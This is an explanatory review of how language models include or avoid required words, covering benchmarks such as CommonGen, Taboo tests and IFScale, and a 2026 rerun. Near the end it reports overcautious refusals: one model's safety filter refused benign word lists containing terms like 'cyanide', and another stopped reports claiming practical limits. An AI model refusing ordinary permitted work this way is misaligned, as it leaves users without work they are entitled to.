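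$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4} \approx 1.5\%$$

(These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that "Cook the pasta" leads to no forbidden words.) *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this problem as the amplification of improbable outputs. Beam search is less prone to it, because "Bring a large pot of milk" keeps its low score and competes with "Cook the pasta". This may partly explain why NeuroLogic could forbid almost the whole catalogue without lowering BLEU-4.

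### Pieces of words and forms of words

A ban on a word is simple only if the word is a single token with a single form. GPT-2 splits "frisbee" into "fr", "is" and "bee", which also occur in harmless words, so a decoder that bans these tokens everywhere blocks those words too. It can instead ban "bee" only after "fr" and "is". *SRS-Stories* mentions that Hugging Face's software library has such an option, "No Bad Words", which adapts the mask to words of several tokens. But by the time this ban applies, the model has already written "fris", and what it writes next may not complete a word.

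The opposite problem arises when a permitted word begins with a forbidden one. A ban on "egg" that acts as soon as those letters appear will also block "eggplant". The checker has to wait for a space or punctuation mark to distinguish the two, and if the word is "egg", the model has already written it by then.

Each word also has several forms that a model treats as distinct. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, counts up to eight: the word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. Banning one form leaves the others available, and a model can also spell out the word from smaller tokens.

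Inflection also makes it harder to keep a banned word out. Jon and colleagues found that translation systems told to avoid a word tended to use it in a different grammatical form. Training on word stems, so that a ban would cover every form, helped somewhat, but the problem persisted in many cases. It affects English recipes less than it would Czech or Italian prose, though a model told to avoid "salt" can still easily write "salted".

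### Asking a model to leave words out

Most users will write the exclusion into a prompt. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models follow such prompts in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. The models wrote marketing emails, reviews, help-page entries and memos about eight products, with 1 to 20 rules in each prompt. One rule was to avoid certain keywords. Llama 3.3 70B followed it 81% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 99.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 99.9%. The other four models, all with downloadable weights, ranged from 75% to 91%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B, so size doesn't explain the differences.

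The pass mark was low, since the scoring program passed any text that left out at least half of the forbidden keywords. Llama 3.3 70B therefore used more than half of the forbidden words in the 19% of cases it failed, and Gemini's score doesn't show that its texts contained none. But some of the bans were awkward. The description of the smartphone mentions its camera, display and battery life, and all three are on the list from which the researchers drew the words to avoid.

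How strongly the context calls for a word makes a large difference. Rana measured this with 2,500 questions that have one natural answer, such as the capital of France. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer in exactly one word, first freely and then with an instruction not to use the expected word. Let $P_0$ be the probability of that word without the ban. Over 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation roughly followed

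$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when $P_0$ was 0.8 or more, though individual questions varied widely around the curve. This suggests that forbidding saffron in a pasta recipe should nearly always work, while forbidding water is much more likely to fail.

Rana also checked the popular idea that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. In most failures, it lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. Rana suggests forbidding a category ("do not mention any cities") instead of naming the word, but hasn't tested this. The 44% is probably too high for ordinary prose, because a model that has to answer in a single word can't use a phrase like "the city on the Seine" instead.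 The result also comes from only one small model from 2024.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines a more natural case, a deployed AI companion called Lita whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words to avoid. Lita mostly obeyed the list. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, in its replies than in texts it wrote without those instructions. But it kept much of the style that the list was meant to suppress. The ellipsis, which the instructions also forbade, still appeared in 13% of its replies to users, and sensory words that were not on the list remained about twice as common as in the users' own messages.

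### Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the five most obvious words for describing it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without reasoning before the answer. The prompt asked for a description of at most 30 words and forbade the listed words and any word with the same root.

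They also tested two ways of enforcing the rule during decoding. The first compiles a list of banned tokens before the model starts, including any token that begins with the stem of a forbidden word or is the beginning of one. The second lets the model write freely and compares the stem of each finished word with the forbidden stems. If there is a match, it goes back to the first token of that word, blocks it at that position and continues. The second method avoids both the "eggplant" problem and the unfinished "fris", but it repeats some work.

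The table shows the percentage of valid descriptions. A description is invalid if it contains a forbidden word, a related form or the target itself.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words not mentioned | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Prompting alone | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Check each word and go back | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

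Reasoning greatly improved the results of prompting alone. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used a forbidden word on about two cards and a related form on one. Human players did no better, avoiding forbidden words and related forms in 97.5% of the descriptions they wrote after some thought and 82.1% of spontaneous ones, although each figure comes from only about 40 descriptions.

Surprisingly, the reasoning model did better with the prompt than with either form of enforcement. Enforcement almost eliminated the forbidden words, but the model gave away the target on 7.7% or 12.4% of cards, depending on the form of enforcement, compared with 2.1% under prompting. Without reasoning, it did so on 17.5%. Enforcement explains only part of this, because the instructions didn't prohibit the target, and gpt-oss-20b without reasoning gave it away on 12.9% of cards even when no words were forbidden. Adding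 the target to the banned words would be an obvious fix, but a decoder would still enforce only the list it receives, whereas a model given the instructions can sometimes infer the list's purpose.

Banning tokens in advance also blocked many words that weren't forbidden. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria". The program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the beginning of "larghezza" ("width"). On average, the program blocked 469 of about 262,000 tokens per card. About 6% of the enforced descriptions switched into another language, which a list of Italian stems does little to prevent.

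People nevertheless guessed the target more often from the enforced descriptions (38%) than from those produced by prompting alone (23%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told not to use certain words becomes overcautious and vague, while one that is blocked from using them has to find a precise paraphrase. The sample was small, with eight people guessing from 80 cards, and both figures are far below the 85% to 95% that people achieved with human descriptions.

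### Omissions and extra items together

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the recipe experiment with current models and count both missing and added ingredients. Li and colleagues asked chat models for recipes with 5, 10 or 15 given ingredients, but scored only whether the recipes included them. SRS-Stories is closer in design, because its stories must use the words a learner is due to review and otherwise only words the learner already knows.

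Research on turning database records into prose uses a similar rule. A prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tells the model to express every given fact and add none, and *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) uses a language model to judge omissions and additions separately. Because the rule applies to facts rather than keywords, a text can follow it using entirely different words, so a program can't check it by matching strings.

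Multiplying separate success rates for inclusion and exclusion would not reliably show how often a model manages both, because the two can conflict. For Llama 3.3 70B, Purpura and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between using the required keywords and avoiding the forbidden ones. The correlation was also negative, but weaker, for the smaller Llama and for Mixtral. The required and forbidden words for each product came from the same five keywords. An email that describes a phone in enough detail to mention its battery life is also likely to mention its camera.

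## Chat models asked for up to 20 keywords

Unlike the models in Lu and colleagues' CommonGen experiment, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had learned to follow written requests. Researchers soon tested whether asking it to use a list of words was enough to make it do so. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. The mistakes and remedies are still of interest, partly because one remedy works with any model that takes text and returns text.

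### Two verdicts in 2023

Two studies from October 2023 seemed to disagree. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) wrote that "lexical constraints are no longer challenging" and did not require new decoding methods. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) concluded that large language models struggle with "fine-grained hard constraints".

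The two studies got nearly the same results on keywords. Both used CommonGen, with its lists of three to five everyday words, and plain prompts such as "Generate a sentence with keywords". Sun and colleagues based their pessimistic verdict on other tasks, such as writing an exact number of words or copying the grammatical structure of another sentence. In their conclusion, they list keywords among the coarse controls that models follow well. Chen and Wan also found that models counted badly. The first two rows of the table give coverage, and the others give the percentage of outputs that met the rule.

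| Constraint | Study | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 3 to 5 keywords | Sun and colleagues | 97.3 | not tested |
| Use about 4 keywords | Chen and Wan | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Put a word in a particular sentence of a story | Chen and Wan | 23 | 87 |
| Give a particular sentence of a story an exact length | Chen and Wan | 8 | 12 |
| Finish a sentence in an exact number of words | Sun and colleagues | 41 | not tested |

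Including a keyword is easier than meeting a word count because the keyword can go almost anywhere and later text can't remove it, while the count depends on every word up to the end. But a fine-tuned GPT-2 got the count right 64% of the time in the last of these tests, so language models can do better than ChatGPT's 41%.

Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised keyword coverage slightly for ChatGPT, to 98.1%, and from 83.5% to 93.0% for LLaMA-7B, a small model without instruction tuning. But Lorandi and Belz found that the Llama 2 chat model included more keywords without examples.

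The evidence did not fully support the remark about decoding, because Chen and Wan did not test any constrained decoder and reported only coverage, which does not show how many sentences are missing keywords. Their revised version of March 2024, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, leaves out the remark and adds the share of sentences that contain every keyword. Both measures count inflected forms of a keyword as matches.

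| Model | Coverage (%) | All-keywords rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95.5 | 84.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.7 | 82.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.0 | 80.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.3 | 72.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 87.3 | 55.3 |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was about as reliable with only a prompt as fine-tuned GPT-2 was with NeuroLogic, which reached 93.9%. The smaller models, all with downloadable weights, left out at least one required word in 16% to 45% of their sentences, even though the lists averaged only four words. The optimism of 2023 was reasonable for OpenAI's models and short lists, but neither study included longer ones.

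### Longer lists of unrelated words

In 2024, Li and colleagues asked chat models to use up to 20 keywords. They began with ordinary CommonGen lists, on which GPT-4 used every keyword 95% of the time, GPT-3.5 91% and Llama 3 8B 63%. Llama 2 13B managed 55%, far below the 84% that Chen and Wan measured for the same model on the same dataset. The two studies used different prompts and sampling settings, and Li and colleagues don't mention inflected forms in their definition of success. The 29-point gap shows that comparing scores across studies can be misleading.

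A later test used words drawn at random from all of CommonGen, so the lists no longer described plausible scenes. GPT-3.5 used all the words 98% of the time when given three, but only 13% when given 15. GPT-4's rate fell less, while Llama 2 7B's fell to about 4% at 15 words.

A longer list offers more chances to fail, but this alone can't explain the drop. Divide the 15 words into five groups of three. If GPT-3.5 had failed on each group 2% of the time, as it did on a list of three, it would have failed on at least one group no more than 10% of the time. It would therefore have used all 15 words in at least

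$$1 - 5 \times 0.02 = 90\%$$

of its sentences, whether or not the failures were independent. The observed rate was 13%, so each word must have become less likely to appear as the list grew.

The typical sentence may still have included nearly all the keywords. If omissions were independent, a 13% rate of including all 15 keywords would correspond to 87% coverage, or about two missing keywords per sentence. The task was also unusual, since few people need a single sentence with 15 unrelated words.

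### Which words go missing

Li and colleagues tested whether the order of the list matters, using 100 sets of keywords at each of six lengths, from 3 to 20 words. They shuffled each set, repeated the test 20 times, and measured coverage at each position. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B were more likely to use words near the beginning of the list, while Llama 2 7B was more likely to use words near the end. The paper contradicts itself about Llama 3 8B. It groups the model with those more likely to use words near the end, but describes a graph in which the model's coverage falls from the first word to the last.

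Li and colleagues suggest putting the most important keywords where the model is most likely to use them. Even two sizes of Llama 2 differ in which end of the list they are more likely to use, so a user would have to test each model. Reordering also can't much increase the share of outputs containing every keyword if it only changes which word is missing.

Chat models left out compound words more often than other words. Li and colleagues mixed 200 compounds, such as "jellyfish" and "anymore", with 200 random words and asked for sentences containing five words from the mixture. GPT-4 included 58% of the compounds and 92% of the other words, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model included 35% and 74%. The models had split every missing compound into parts, as if writing "jelly" and "fish" separately.

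Chen and Wan noticed the opposite mistake, in which a keyword appears only inside a longer word. GPT-4 had to use "pile, fall, ground, jump, snow" and wrote about a heavy "snowfall" without using "fall" as a separate word. ChatGPT turned "work" into "workers". Both groups of researchers blame tokenization, since a model handles pieces of words and may not treat a keyword as a unit. That is plausible, but neither group tested it, for example by comparing compounds that are single tokens with compounds that are several. The prompts may also be a cause, because "Generate a sentence using the following keywords" doesn't rule out "jelly fish", and many people would accept "snowfall" as a use of "fall".

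### Attention to the list

Chen and Wan also examined the internals of some of the open models to find out why they omit keywords. They first trained a probe, a simple linear function that takes the model's internal activations at each token and predicts how many keywords the sentence has used so far. Its predictions correlated with the true count at 0.85 to 0.90, and they conclude that the models may keep track of their progress through the list. The evidence is weak because the count rises as a sentence goes on, so a probe that detected only how far the sentence had got would also do well.

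Chen and Wan also estimated how much each earlier token contributes to the choice of the next one. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the words of the answer so far mattered much more than the listed keywords in nearly every layer. They infer that the models attend too little to the list. But any model needs the most recent words to write a grammatical sentence, and Chen and Wan don't compare complete sentences with incomplete ones.

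Their better evidence comes from changing the attention and seeing what happens. At each step, a model gives every earlier token i a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each token influences the result. The method, Attention Re-anchoring, multiplies the scores of the keywords:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i s_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j s_j}}, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} 1.65 & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to a keyword} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

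The all-keywords rate rose from 82.2% to 88.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 80.4% to 89.0% for Mistral 7B, while a measure of fluency hardly changed. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internals. It removed about 40% of the failures, so weak attention to the list can be only part of the explanation. The formula may also not be ideal, since multiplying a negative score makes it more negative and reduces attention to that keyword.

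### Why temperature doesn't help

Sampling settings are easier to change. Li and colleagues varied three of them on lists of ten keywords: temperature, from 0.05 to 1; top-k, which limits the choice to the k most probable tokens; and top-p, which limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. For each model, coverage differed by no more than four percentage points between the best and worst settings.

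We can learn little about constrained decoding from this, because none of these settings uses the keyword list. If a model gives "ball" a higher probability than "frisbee", a lower temperature makes "ball" even more likely, whether or not "frisbee" is a required word. A constrained decoder would take into account whether "frisbee" is required.

Other ways of choosing probable or varied texts have the same limitation. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* describes a test in which Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, had to write a short sentence with all the words from a CommonGen list "without rewording". Coverage stayed below 18% with every sampling and search method tested. Other models of this size score so much higher that the prompt or the scoring probably contributed to the low figure.

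### Recipes, biographies and client profiles

Li and colleagues also tested the models on three more practical tasks, with three worked examples in each prompt. The models wrote recipes from lists of ingredients, short biographies from Wikipedia tables, and profiles of bank clients from details such as age, job and credit score. The table gives the all-keywords rate for each number of required items.

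| Task and number of items | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, 5 | 100 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| Recipe, 10 | 80 | 42 | 27 | 21 |
| Recipe, 15 | 45 | 54 | 17 | 5 |
| Biography, 5 | 100 | 97 | 84 | 87 |
| Biography, 10 | 87 | 80 | 45 | 21 |
| Biography, 15 | 91 | 77 | 39 | 21 |
| Profile, 5 | 97 | 90 | 73 | 69 |
| Profile, 10 | 96 | 72 | 42 | 28 |

GPT-3.5 used all 15 items in 54% of recipes and 77% of biographies, compared with 13% of sentences made from random words. The number of keywords it could handle evidently varied with the task. A recipe or biography has more room than a sentence, and its items are related to each other. The worked examples may also have helped.

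GPT-3.5 did better with 15 ingredients than with ten, and better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The lists came from a pool of only 100 ingredients, so there may have been few recipes, and chance could explain the reversal. It is also unclear what counted as success in the biography test. Li and colleagues write that they took the keywords from the tables' headers, which in their example include "Nationality" and "Occupation", but their sample biography calls Walter Extra a German aircraft designer and contains neither word.

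The researchers noticed that the models tended to state a plan in the first sentence of a recipe, such as a chicken and mushroom risotto. This seemed to help with five ingredients. With 15, the first sentence named only a few, and the rest of the recipe tended to follow that plan and leave out the other ingredients. The researchers observed this by reading the outputs and didn't test it by forbidding the opening sentence or asking for a complete plan.

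The sample recipe for milk, beef and rice also calls for cheddar, butter, paprika, salt and pepper. It counts as a success here because the task allowed additions, but it would have failed under the stricter rule in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

### Divide and Conquer

The same models did well on short lists, so Li and colleagues handled long ones with a procedure called Divide and Conquer, which works as follows.

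1. The model writes a text from the full list of keywords.
2. A program compares the text with the list and finds the missing words.
3. The model writes a new text from the missing words only.
4. The procedure merges the new text with the old one. If any words are still missing, it returns to step 3, up to a set number of rounds.

Suppose the list is beef, rice, milk and strawberries, and the first draft is a beef and rice casserole. The program finds that milk and strawberries are missing, the model writes a second recipe that uses them, and the two recipes are merged.

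With up to five rounds, Llama 2 7B's success rate on recipes with 15 ingredients rose from 5% to 98%. Llama 2 13B reached at least 94% on every task and list length, and GPT-3.5 reached 100% on all. On sentences with 15 random words, Llama 2 7B's failure rate fell from about 96% to 3% in four rounds. Rejection sampling, which discards an incomplete text and starts again, reduced the failure rate only slightly.

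A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each keyword in a prompt has an 80% chance of appearing in the text, independently of the others. One attempt at 15 keywords then succeeds with probability $0.8^{15} \approx 3.5\%$, close to the 4% for Llama 2 7B. The chance that at least one of five fresh attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8^{15})^5 \approx 16\%$$

If each round instead keeps the words it has found and asks only for the rest, a keyword is still missing after five rounds only if it has failed five times. The chance that none is missing is

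$$(1 - 0.2^5)^{15} \approx 99.5\%$$

This assumes that merging never loses a word. It also doesn't account for the models doing better on short lists, which makes the later rounds even easier.

Divide and Conquer needs no token probabilities, so it works with a commercial service that only accepts and returns text. It takes more computation than a single prompt, because each extra round requires writing another text and merging it. The large gain also shows that even Llama 2 7B could use almost all of the words when given only a few at a time, though it could not reliably get through a long list in one pass.

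### Checking with a program or with the model

The program in step 2 matters because a model may be a poor judge of its own omissions. Chen and Wan asked open models whether the sentences they had just written contained all the keywords, and compared the answers with a program's. They scored the answers with F1, which combines two rates: how often a "yes" was correct, and how many of the complete sentences received a "yes". Llama 2 7B scored 90.1 out of 100, which sounds good. But consider a model that always answers "yes". If a is the share of sentences that really are complete, the first rate is a and the second is 1, so

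$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1 + a}$$

With the all-keywords rates given earlier, this comes to 90.2 for Llama 2 7B and 71.3 for Falcon 7B, close to their actual scores of 90.1 and 71.2. The test therefore gives no sign that either model could recognise an incomplete sentence, although Chen and Wan treat high scores as evidence of understanding.

Self-critique produced higher keyword coverage with a stronger model. *Self-Refine* (2023) has a model comment on its own draft and then revise it, and tests this on CommonGen-Hard, which requires one sentence to include 20 to 30 given words. *THOUGHTSCULPT* (2024) reports that this procedure reached 98.5% coverage with GPT-4 and 70.0% with GPT-3.5. Searching over several possible revisions raised these figures to 99.1% and 79.6%. If omissions were independent, 98.5% coverage would still mean that about a third of sentences with 25 required words missed at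 least one.

In an example from *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), a sentence began with "Walking", but the model's feedback listed "walk" as missing. In the next round, the feedback no longer listed it. A program can also apply a bad rule for word forms, but it applies the same rule every time, and users can correct that rule. Writing such a program for an inclusion list takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to leave the check to the model.

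In the published version of Divide and Conquer, the program checks each new text for keywords before merging it, but never checks the merged result. If merging drops a keyword, the loop will not put it back. The high success rates suggest that this was rare, but a working system should check the final text.

### What merging does to the text

A merged text can contain every keyword and still not be what the user asked for. If a model combines a recipe for beef and rice with one for a strawberry milkshake, the text still describes two dishes. Merging them into a single dish may produce something unappetizing, such as a casserole with strawberries. New text may also add ingredients, which would be a serious fault if the user had ruled out additions.

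A model has similar problems when it revises a single sentence. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* reports that repeated refinement often makes the sentence longer with each version. In one example, a motorcycle owner "performed a quick tricep kiss on the dance floor's central axis" and then "paused to listen to a report". A sentence with more than 20 required words has to be long, but a user who wanted something readable would probably prefer several sentences.

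Li and colleagues acknowledge that merging may harm coherence. They compared 20 texts that GPT-4o wrote using Divide and Conquer with 20 that it wrote without the procedure. Five volunteers gave both sets the maximum score of 5 for readability and fluency. Coherence averaged 4.88 with the procedure and 4.94 without it. GPT-4 Turbo gave similar ratings.

These scores are reassuring about GPT-4o's prose, but the sample is small, and nearly every text received top marks, so a difference would be hard to detect. GPT-4o may also have needed few merges because it is a strong model. Li and colleagues report no ratings for Llama 2 7B, which gained the most from the procedure and probably needed the most merges. None of the criteria covered whether people would want to cook the recipes.

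## Business reports with hundreds to thousands of required words

Li and colleagues' lists ended at 20 keywords. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) went up to 500 in a single text with IFScale, the test they introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They wanted to know how many rules a company can put in one prompt before a model starts to ignore some of them. Keywords are convenient for this because researchers can add as many as they need.

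### How IFScale works

Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models from seven providers to write professional business reports that contain every word on a list. Each line of the list reads "Include the exact word", followed by the word. The lists range from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10. The researchers drew five random lists of each length, so each model wrote 250 reports.

The words come from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, picked up to 500 terms from each filing. The researchers then removed duplicates, very rare words, variants of the same word, and words too close in meaning to another. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a still smaller model, to estimate how improbable each remaining word was, and kept the 500 hardest. These include "debt" and "merger" but also "subrogation" and "electromyography".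 Every list mixes easier and harder words in similar proportions so that lists of the same length are similarly hard.

A program searches the report for each required word, ignoring capitalization and formatting. The matching is stricter than in CommonGen, since "customers" doesn't count as "customer". The paper calls the share of words found "accuracy", which is the same as coverage.

A model could get full marks by printing the list of required words, so the researchers asked again whenever a response contained ten or more single words separated by commas. They also asked again if the response had fewer than 20 words, which they treated as a refusal, or if o4-mini judged the report incoherent. These retries favour the models somewhat, so a user who sends the prompt once could get worse results.

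The check for reports that simply list the required words may have missed a few. When given 500 words, Llama 4 Maverick included an average of 27.7% of them, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points over five reports. This fits one report that contained every word and four that contained about 10% each. The figures for 250 words also fit one perfect report and four poor ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that Maverick processes instructions differently from other models. A simpler explanation is that one report in five included the whole list in a layout the check didn't detect, such as one word per line.

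### From 10 words to 500

The table gives coverage, in percent, for eight of the models.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Grok 3 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
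| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0 | 65.6 | 41.8 | 18.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, left out or altered about 155 of 500 required words. The stronger models had hardly any trouble with 50, a big improvement on the chat models of 2024. Yet *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that one of those 2024 models, GPT-4o, followed a keyword instruction 98% of the time when the prompt contained no other instruction.

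Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 show threshold decay, in which a model is nearly perfect up to some number of required words, here 150 or more, and then gets worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decline steadily and roughly linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout show what the paper calls exponential decay, in which a model falls steeply at once and then levels off, here at 7% to 15%.

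The third shape looks less mysterious in absolute numbers. Llama 4 Scout used about 27 words from a list of 50, 27 from a list of 100, 23 from a list of 250 and 34 from a list of 500. If a model uses about c words however long the list is, its coverage on a list of N words is

$$\text{coverage} \approx \frac{c}{N}$$

which falls steeply and then flattens. GPT-4o's count did rise, from 41 words out of 50 to 77 out of 500, but slowly. It took between 9 and 16 seconds per report at every list length in the paper's main table, so it probably wrote reports of much the same length and ran out of room. Some words will also have appeared by chance, since the vocabulary contains "annual", "revenue" and "financial". A set of reports written without any list would have shown how many.

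The response time of o4-mini rose from 12 seconds for 10 words to 436 seconds for 250, then fell to 29 seconds for 500. Between 250 and 500 words, its coverage fell from 86.8% to 34.4%. At medium effort, o3's response time fell from 66 seconds to 26 as its coverage fell from 91.8% to 51.6%. These models evidently did much less work on the longest lists, so the sudden drop in coverage may reflect how much effort they put into a request more than how many words they could keep track of. At high effort, o3 took 158 seconds on 500 words and scored 11 points higher than at medium effort.

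Reasoning didn't always help. At 500 words, Claude Opus 4 improved from 44.6% to 52.1% with reasoning switched on, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.9% to 39.9%. With five reports per length and standard deviations of 7 to 14 points, neither difference is reliable.

### Omissions, altered words and position in the list

Jaroslawicz and colleagues split the errors into omissions and modifications. In a modification, the report uses a related form of the required word, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". On lists of 50 words, GPT-4o made almost twice as many modifications as omissions. At 500 words, it made 14 omissions for every modification, and Llama 4 Scout made 35. The ratio of omissions to modifications rose for most models as the lists grew, though o3 still made only about six omissions per modification at 500 words.

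The real share of modifications is probably higher, because the program counts an error as a modification only if the report contains at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. One of the paper's examples is "accountable" in place of "accountability", but the two words share only the first nine of the 14 letters in "accountability", so this would be an omission under the stated rule.

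To test the effect of position, the researchers divided each list into thirds and compared the error rate in the last third with that in the first. For most models, the ratio was highest for lists of around 150 to 200 words, where words in the last third were often two or three times as likely to be missing as those in the first. On the longest lists, the ratio mostly fell to between 1 and 1.5. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models given too many instructions no longer follow early ones more reliably and instead fail uniformly across the list.

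The ratio falls partly because errors in the first third limit how high it can go. If a model misses 80% of the words in the first third, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if the model misses every word in the last third. With 500 words, the ratio stayed higher for models with fewer errors, at 1.78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.69 for o3. Putting the most important words first may therefore still help a strong model with a very long list. On Li and colleagues' shorter lists, some models were more likely to include the last words, but IFScale shows little sign of that once the lists are long enough to cause many errors.

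### Do the reports make sense?

The researchers had o4-mini rate every report for coherence from 1 to 10, including the reports they had rejected. Most models' scores held steady or dropped slightly as the lists of required words grew, but those of o3 and o4-mini fell below 6, the lowest score for a plausible report. Short reports are a likely reason. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so if it had used the whole list, at least a third of its words would have been required ones. But Grok 3 wrote about as much and kept a high score.

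However, a sample from Grok 3 raises doubts about what a high score means. Its imaginary company, TechNova, builds a "gigafactory" for batteries, develops hydrogen fuel cells, sells blockchain-based shares, works on a "neural cortex interface" and runs a healthcare division with a pharmacy formulary. Each sentence is grammatical, and most could appear in some company's annual report. The rating scale lists mixing finance, biotech and human resources as a typical fault of a text that deserves a 4. The judge's score may reflect the quality of the individual sentences more than whether one company could plausibly do all this.

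### The rerun of May 2026

In May 2026, Laurie Voss repeated the test for Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were still available. With the original prompt and vocabulary, their curves had the same shapes, and their scores differed from the original ones by less than three points on short lists and by up to about ten on lists of 500.

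Arize attributes the ten-point difference to noise, but its article doesn't say which model the difference was for. Noise is a plausible explanation for Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores at 500 words had a standard deviation of ten points in the original test, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose standard deviation was under three.

Newer models scored 100% on lists of 500 words. Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary several times, eventually to 10,000 words, to find where these models failed. The number of calls in the table covers the whole project, including trial runs.

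| Model | Coverage on longer lists | Typical failure | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Falls from about 750 words; nearly half missing at 2,000 | Omissions | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half missing at 5,000 | Refusals, then omissions | 1,326, including its use as a judge |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000, unpredictable beyond | Little or no report | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 99% up to 5,000, with a dip at 4,000 | Refusals and unfinished reports | 92 |

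The article's headline figure is a tenfold improvement in a year, from a limit of 200 to 300 words to about 2,000, but the improvement varies widely by model. If the old limit is taken as 250 words, the new limit is about three times as high for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about twenty times as high for GPT-5.5.

### Refusals, spent budgets and unfinished reports

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro failed mainly by leaving out more and more of the required words, as the 2025 models had. The other three often failed to produce a complete report.

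With Claude Opus 4.7, the cause was a safety filter. Anthropic's service returned a refusal when the list contained certain combinations of words, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", and longer lists were more likely to contain one. Arize ran the whole vocabulary through OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful content, and removed the flagged words, but Opus still refused so often that Arize had to retry many times. The curve for Opus therefore shows how many of the required words it used when it wrote a report, not how often a user would get one. Removing flagged words also doesn't help users who need them, such as someone writing a safety sheet that mentions cyanide.

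Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of output tokens on lists of more than 5,000 required words. Providers limit how many tokens a model can produce in one response, and the reasoning before the answer counts towards that limit. Reasoning can help a model keep track of a long list, but Gemini sometimes used all its tokens on reasoning and returned little or no report.

GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through with a message that the report "cannot be produced in full within the practical response limits of this interface". Arize concedes that the objection is reasonable, since few people would want a business report on no particular subject that has to include 5,000 given words. It describes these refusals as a problem with very long lists, but the message it quotes is about a list of 4,000 words, within the range where GPT-5.5 supposedly held 99%. A refusal like this one may well have caused the dip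 at 4,000.

An unfinished report is easy to miss if the reader checks only the beginning. A program that counts the keywords would catch it immediately.

### How far to trust the rerun

The result at 500 required words is the most convincing, because the new models were given the same words and prompt as the old ones. The best score in 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.9%, and noise is very unlikely to explain a rise from that to 100%.

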